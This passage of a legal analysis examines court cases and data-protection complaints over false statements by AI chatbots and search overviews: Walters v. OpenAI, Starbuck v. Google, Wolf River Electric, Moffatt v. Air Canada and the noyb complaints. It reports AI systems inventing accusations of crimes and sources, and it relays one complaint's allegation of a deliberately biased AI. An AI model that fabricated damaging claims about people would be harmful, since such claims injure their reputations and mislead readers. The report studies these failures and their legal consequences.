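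Riehl hardly needed the warnings, because he had the real complaint, knew that Walters had no role in the foundation's finances, and had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before. He searched for the embezzlement story, found nothing, and called the head of the foundation, who told him that it was made up. He never published it. But OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its brief that Riehl testified that he suspected for a moment that ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. So even a reader who knew Walters and had seen the warnings briefly thought the story might be true.

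### Why OpenAI won

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts about the claimant. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the central passage, in which the judge reasoned that a user with Riehl's experience and the repeated disclaimers would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. She added that Riehl did not in fact believe it. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, she considered the lack of defamatory meaning sufficient to decide the case. (The same report says that the claim also failed because nobody had published the accusation. Other accounts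 do not mention this ground, and telling one other person is normally enough for publication in defamation law.)

The Georgia court found no defamation partly because a reader would be expected to check. The Munich court reasoned nearly the opposite way in paragraph 43, holding Google liable even though readers could have checked.

OpenAI had supported its argument with older cases on cautious language. In one of them, the publisher had hedged the disputed statement itself with phrases such as "we believe", which gave readers reason to doubt that particular claim. The line under every ChatGPT answer does not single out any claim. OpenAI also cited a New York decision about a disclaimer covering the accuracy of everything in a report, which is closer to ChatGPT's disclaimer.

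The second ground was fault. In the United States, an ordinary claimant must show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason held that Walters, whose programme has an audience of 1.2 million, was a public figure but would have lost under either standard.

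On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done (Dori, 2025, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*). OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut that testimony. The judge found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care by making those efforts and by repeatedly warning users, so the disclaimers helped OpenAI on this issue too.

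Walters had argued that OpenAI's disclaimers counted against it. His brief compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits before each story that it may not be true, and argued that a company which constantly announces that its product invents things must know it is spreading falsehoods. This resembles Strunk's warning that a disclaimer can serve as an admission. The argument failed in Georgia because actual malice must be shown for the particular statement. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a comment from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes the judge's finding that nobody at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received "would probably be false". The judge also rejected the argument that releasing a fallible model is negligent in itself, because accepting it would amount to imposing strict liability.

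The third ground concerned damages and was unrelated to warnings. Walters conceded at his deposition that he had suffered no actual damage. The ABA Journal notes that he could not get punitive damages either, because he had not asked for a retraction. Since the subject was of public concern, he would also have had to prove actual malice to get punitive damages or damages that a court presumes without proof.

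### How much the disclaimers mattered

OpenAI would very probably have won without any general disclaimer, because Riehl would still have had the real complaint in front of him and Walters would still have suffered no damage. The warnings strengthened the first two grounds, but the judge never had to decide whether they would have been enough if the reader had known nothing about Walters and believed the story.

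Goldman points out that if such disclaimers were enough to prevent liability, these lawsuits would be pointless. He thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about stronger ones. AEI is more enthusiastic and expects the ruling to encourage companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. The reduction in errors depends on courts continuing to demand both, because if a warning were enough, a company could add one sentence and skip the more expensive work.

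Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that disclaimers will keep their legal weight as people come to trust AI more. A court that asks how a reasonable user understands an answer would then have to consider users who read the warning and believe the answer anyway. Tedone, who practises in London, suggests that Walters might also lose in England, but for a different reason. Since 2013 English law has required a claimant to show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement. English courts have also not yet settled who counts as the publisher of an AI's answer.

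### Starbuck v. Google

On 24 July 2026 a judge in Delaware refused to dismiss a defamation claim against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker. He is seeking 15 million dollars, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The opinion, Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a shooting and taking part in the attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck says the statements and the sources the AI gave for them are all invented, and Google does not contend that the statements are true.

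Google argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable person could have relied on the answers, and that warning users is inconsistent with actual malice. The judge accepted neither argument at this stage. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, and Google had not put one into evidence in a form the judge could use, so she did not know what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Google asked her to take notice of their contents anyway, but she declined and left the matter until after discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence.

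The judge postponed the question of whether disclaimers work, so it would be wrong to report this as a ruling that they do not. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is conceivable, and the judge has to assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true. This standard helped Starbuck considerably. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to showing false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and to a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he could hardly call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its admissions. The judge replied that the admissions might be true. Claims Journal (2026), an insurance news site, quotes her as calling the theory "sensational".

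The Georgia case also survived a motion to dismiss. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint*, from January 2024, gives no reasons, and OpenAI won the case sixteen months later. Google could still win too.

Two passages of the Delaware opinion could still weaken a disclaimer defence later. Adams noted that Delaware law does not require a claimant to show that anyone believed the statement, only that a recipient would understand it as defamatory. Disbelief like Riehl's, which helped OpenAI a great deal, would therefore matter less in Delaware. She also observed that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood. If Starbuck could prove that Google designed its AI to defame him, which seems unlikely, a notice about accidental mistakes would be irrelevant.

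#### What notice changes

OpenAI first heard about the false answer from Walters's lawsuit, whereas Starbuck says he alerted Google repeatedly. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 about Bard, a chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini, and a Google employee corresponded with him about it. He wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters before the first of the 22 statements appeared.

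Google told the press that the lawsuit mostly concerned errors by Bard that it had dealt with in 2023, but every statement listed in the opinion dates from 2025.

A public figure can use notice to prove the knowledge that Walters could not. But the claimant has to show that the people responsible for the publication had that knowledge, and it is unclear who they are when a model writes the text. Google argued that a letter to its legal department is not notice to its engineers. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers fell outside the responsible group and left the question for later. She also had not seen the letters, so it is not yet clear whether they identified any of the 22 statements. A letter that refers only to "false information" would be much weaker evidence than one that quotes the accusation and explains why it is untrue.

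Google did not rely on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for content that others supply. In *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the Hoover Institution's discussion of the case, the speakers explain why they think the law does not cover AI-generated text. The Munich court rejected the European hosting exemption for much the same reason.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

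The American case most like the Munich one concerns Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after reading on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices and that it had settled. No such lawsuit existed. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that an AI Overview stated the company was "currently facing" one.

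The case closely parallels Verlagshaus24. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* reports that Google's search box suggested the settlement when someone typed the company's name, and that the company tried without success to correct the error through Google's own tools. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint also alleges that none of the pages linked in the overview reported a lawsuit by the attorney general.

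Wolf River sued Google on 11 March 2025. Google moved the case to a federal court, but a judge there sent it back in January 2026 because Google had acted too late. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) explains that Google could tell from an earlier letter, which claimed more than 24 million dollars in damages, that the case qualified for federal court. The case is back in Minnesota state court, and there appears to be no ruling yet on the merits or on disclaimers.

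If the case gets that far, it will test disclaimers much better than Walters did. The readers were ordinary customers with no inside knowledge, and the company can point to contracts it lost. Google would have to argue that a reasonable customer would not have taken the statement as fact, although several customers apparently did. The company may also count as a private claimant, in which case it would need to prove only negligence.

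### The Munich facts under the Georgia reasoning

Much of the difference between the rulings arises because the Munich publishers asked for an injunction, while the American claimants want damages.

| Issue | US defamation claim for damages | German order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Whether a reasonable reader would take the statement as fact | How an unbiased, reasonable audience would understand the statement |
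| Fault | At least negligence; actual malice for public figures | None |
| Truth | The claimant usually has to prove falsity | The speaker has to support seriously damaging factual claims |
| Harm | Actual damage, unless the law presumes it | An unlawful statement and a risk of repetition |
| Result | Money | A ban, with fines for breaking it |

In the United States, a warning can help the defendant on what the statement meant, whether the defendant took reasonable care, and whether it acted with actual malice. In a German injunction case, a warning can help only on meaning, so even a judge who thought as highly of OpenAI's precautions as Cason did could not treat them as a defence.

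If the Munich publishers had sued in Georgia, Google would probably have failed on the first ground of the decision there. Cason judged the text as read by Riehl, who had the true document and had seen warnings throughout. A customer who followed Google's suggestion and asked about Verlagshaus24 had neither, as far as the Munich judgment shows. The overview also presented a lawyers' warning as support, without first stating that it could not read its sources. Google could improve its position by proving that a line about possible mistakes was visible, but it would still lack a reader who knew as much as Riehl did.

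The publishers would find it harder to prove fault. They would have to show what a careful search company does to prevent such errors, which Walters never tried to do. Evidence that software can compare a summary with its sources would be a good start. They could also argue that Google was careless by 10 February at the latest, when a similar overview appeared eight days after their letter. If a court regarded them as public figures, they would have to prove that the responsible people at Google knew the accusation was false, and their claims over the two January overviews would then almost certainly fail.

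An American court would probably also have put the burden of proof on the plaintiffs, requiring them to disprove the claims about unanswered telephones and locked digital content. In Munich, Google had to support those claims. The plaintiffs would also have needed evidence of damage, such as cancelled subscriptions.

Even if the publishers had won in the United States, they probably would not have obtained a ban so quickly. American courts are very reluctant to ban speech before a full trial because the Constitution protects free expression. Walters waited almost two years for a judgment, while the publishers got their ban less than four months after their first letter.

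Walters might have done better in a German court, where he would not have needed to show fault or damage. OpenAI could have argued that, given its warnings and what Riehl knew, the answer did not amount to an accusation. The failed attempts to reproduce the answer would have helped OpenAI less, because German courts presume that an infringement may happen again.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A 2024 Canadian case is often cited alongside these rulings, though it did not involve harm to anyone's reputation. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to its reply, he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not allow this and refused the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims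 online.

The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which stated the policy correctly. The law firm Lerners notes that Moffatt had not opened the page. Rivers (2024) still decided for him in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Business Law Today reports that Rivers rejected the argument that Moffatt should have found the right information elsewhere on the site, because a customer need not check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

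The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which protects people who lose money because they reasonably relied on careless, untrue information from someone who owed them a duty of care. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal found that Air Canada owed chatbot users this duty and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

In a case like Moffatt's, the injured person is the reader, whereas in defamation it is the person the text is about, who may never have seen it. A disclaimer is therefore potentially stronger against someone like Moffatt than against Verlagshaus24. If the chatbot had clearly told him to confirm the refund rules before booking, the airline could have argued that his reliance was unreasonable. No comparable argument could be made against the publishers, because they had not relied on the text.

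Moffatt supports the Munich court on only one point, that a correct page behind a link need not excuse a false answer. Moffatt binds no other court. The tribunal rejected an argument about a link, so its decision gives little guidance on prominent warnings.

### Data protection and the duty of accuracy

European data protection law lets people challenge inaccurate information about themselves, regardless of how readers understand the text. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and obliges companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can demand a correction and complain to a supervisory authority if they do not get one.

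The Vienna-based campaign group noyb has filed two such complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person, which would also have suppressed accurate information. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

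noyb argues that a small notice about possible mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy, because a company cannot exempt itself from a legal duty by announcing that it may not fulfil it. OpenAI replied to the Norwegian complaint in the press that it concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which had since gained a web search that made it more accurate. noyb acknowledged that the chatbot no longer called Holmen a murderer, but objected that the false data might still be in the model.

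European regulators have given noyb some support. In a May 2024 report, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that OpenAI should tell users about ChatGPT's limited reliability, but that doing so was not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. The report was preliminary and decided no complaint. OpenAI's best counterargument is that the GDPR judges accuracy relative to the company's purpose in using the data. Britain's data protection authority took a similar approach in a 2024 consultation, suggesting that a tool for creative writing needs less accuracy than one people use to find facts. It also saw a role for clear information about a model's reliability. This approach helps a company less if it offers its chatbot for looking things up.

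The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI runs its European business from Dublin. The Irish authority said in March 2025 that it was still handling the case. It is unclear whether the Irish or Norwegian authority has since reached a decision.

Only individuals can complain to a data protection authority about false statements, so the Munich publishers, as companies, could not. The doctor in Aachen could have, and so could a manager whom an AI Overview accuses by name. Four of Wolf River's officers joined the company's lawsuit because overviews had named them too. In Europe, they could have used this route, while the company would have had to rely on its reputation rights in court.
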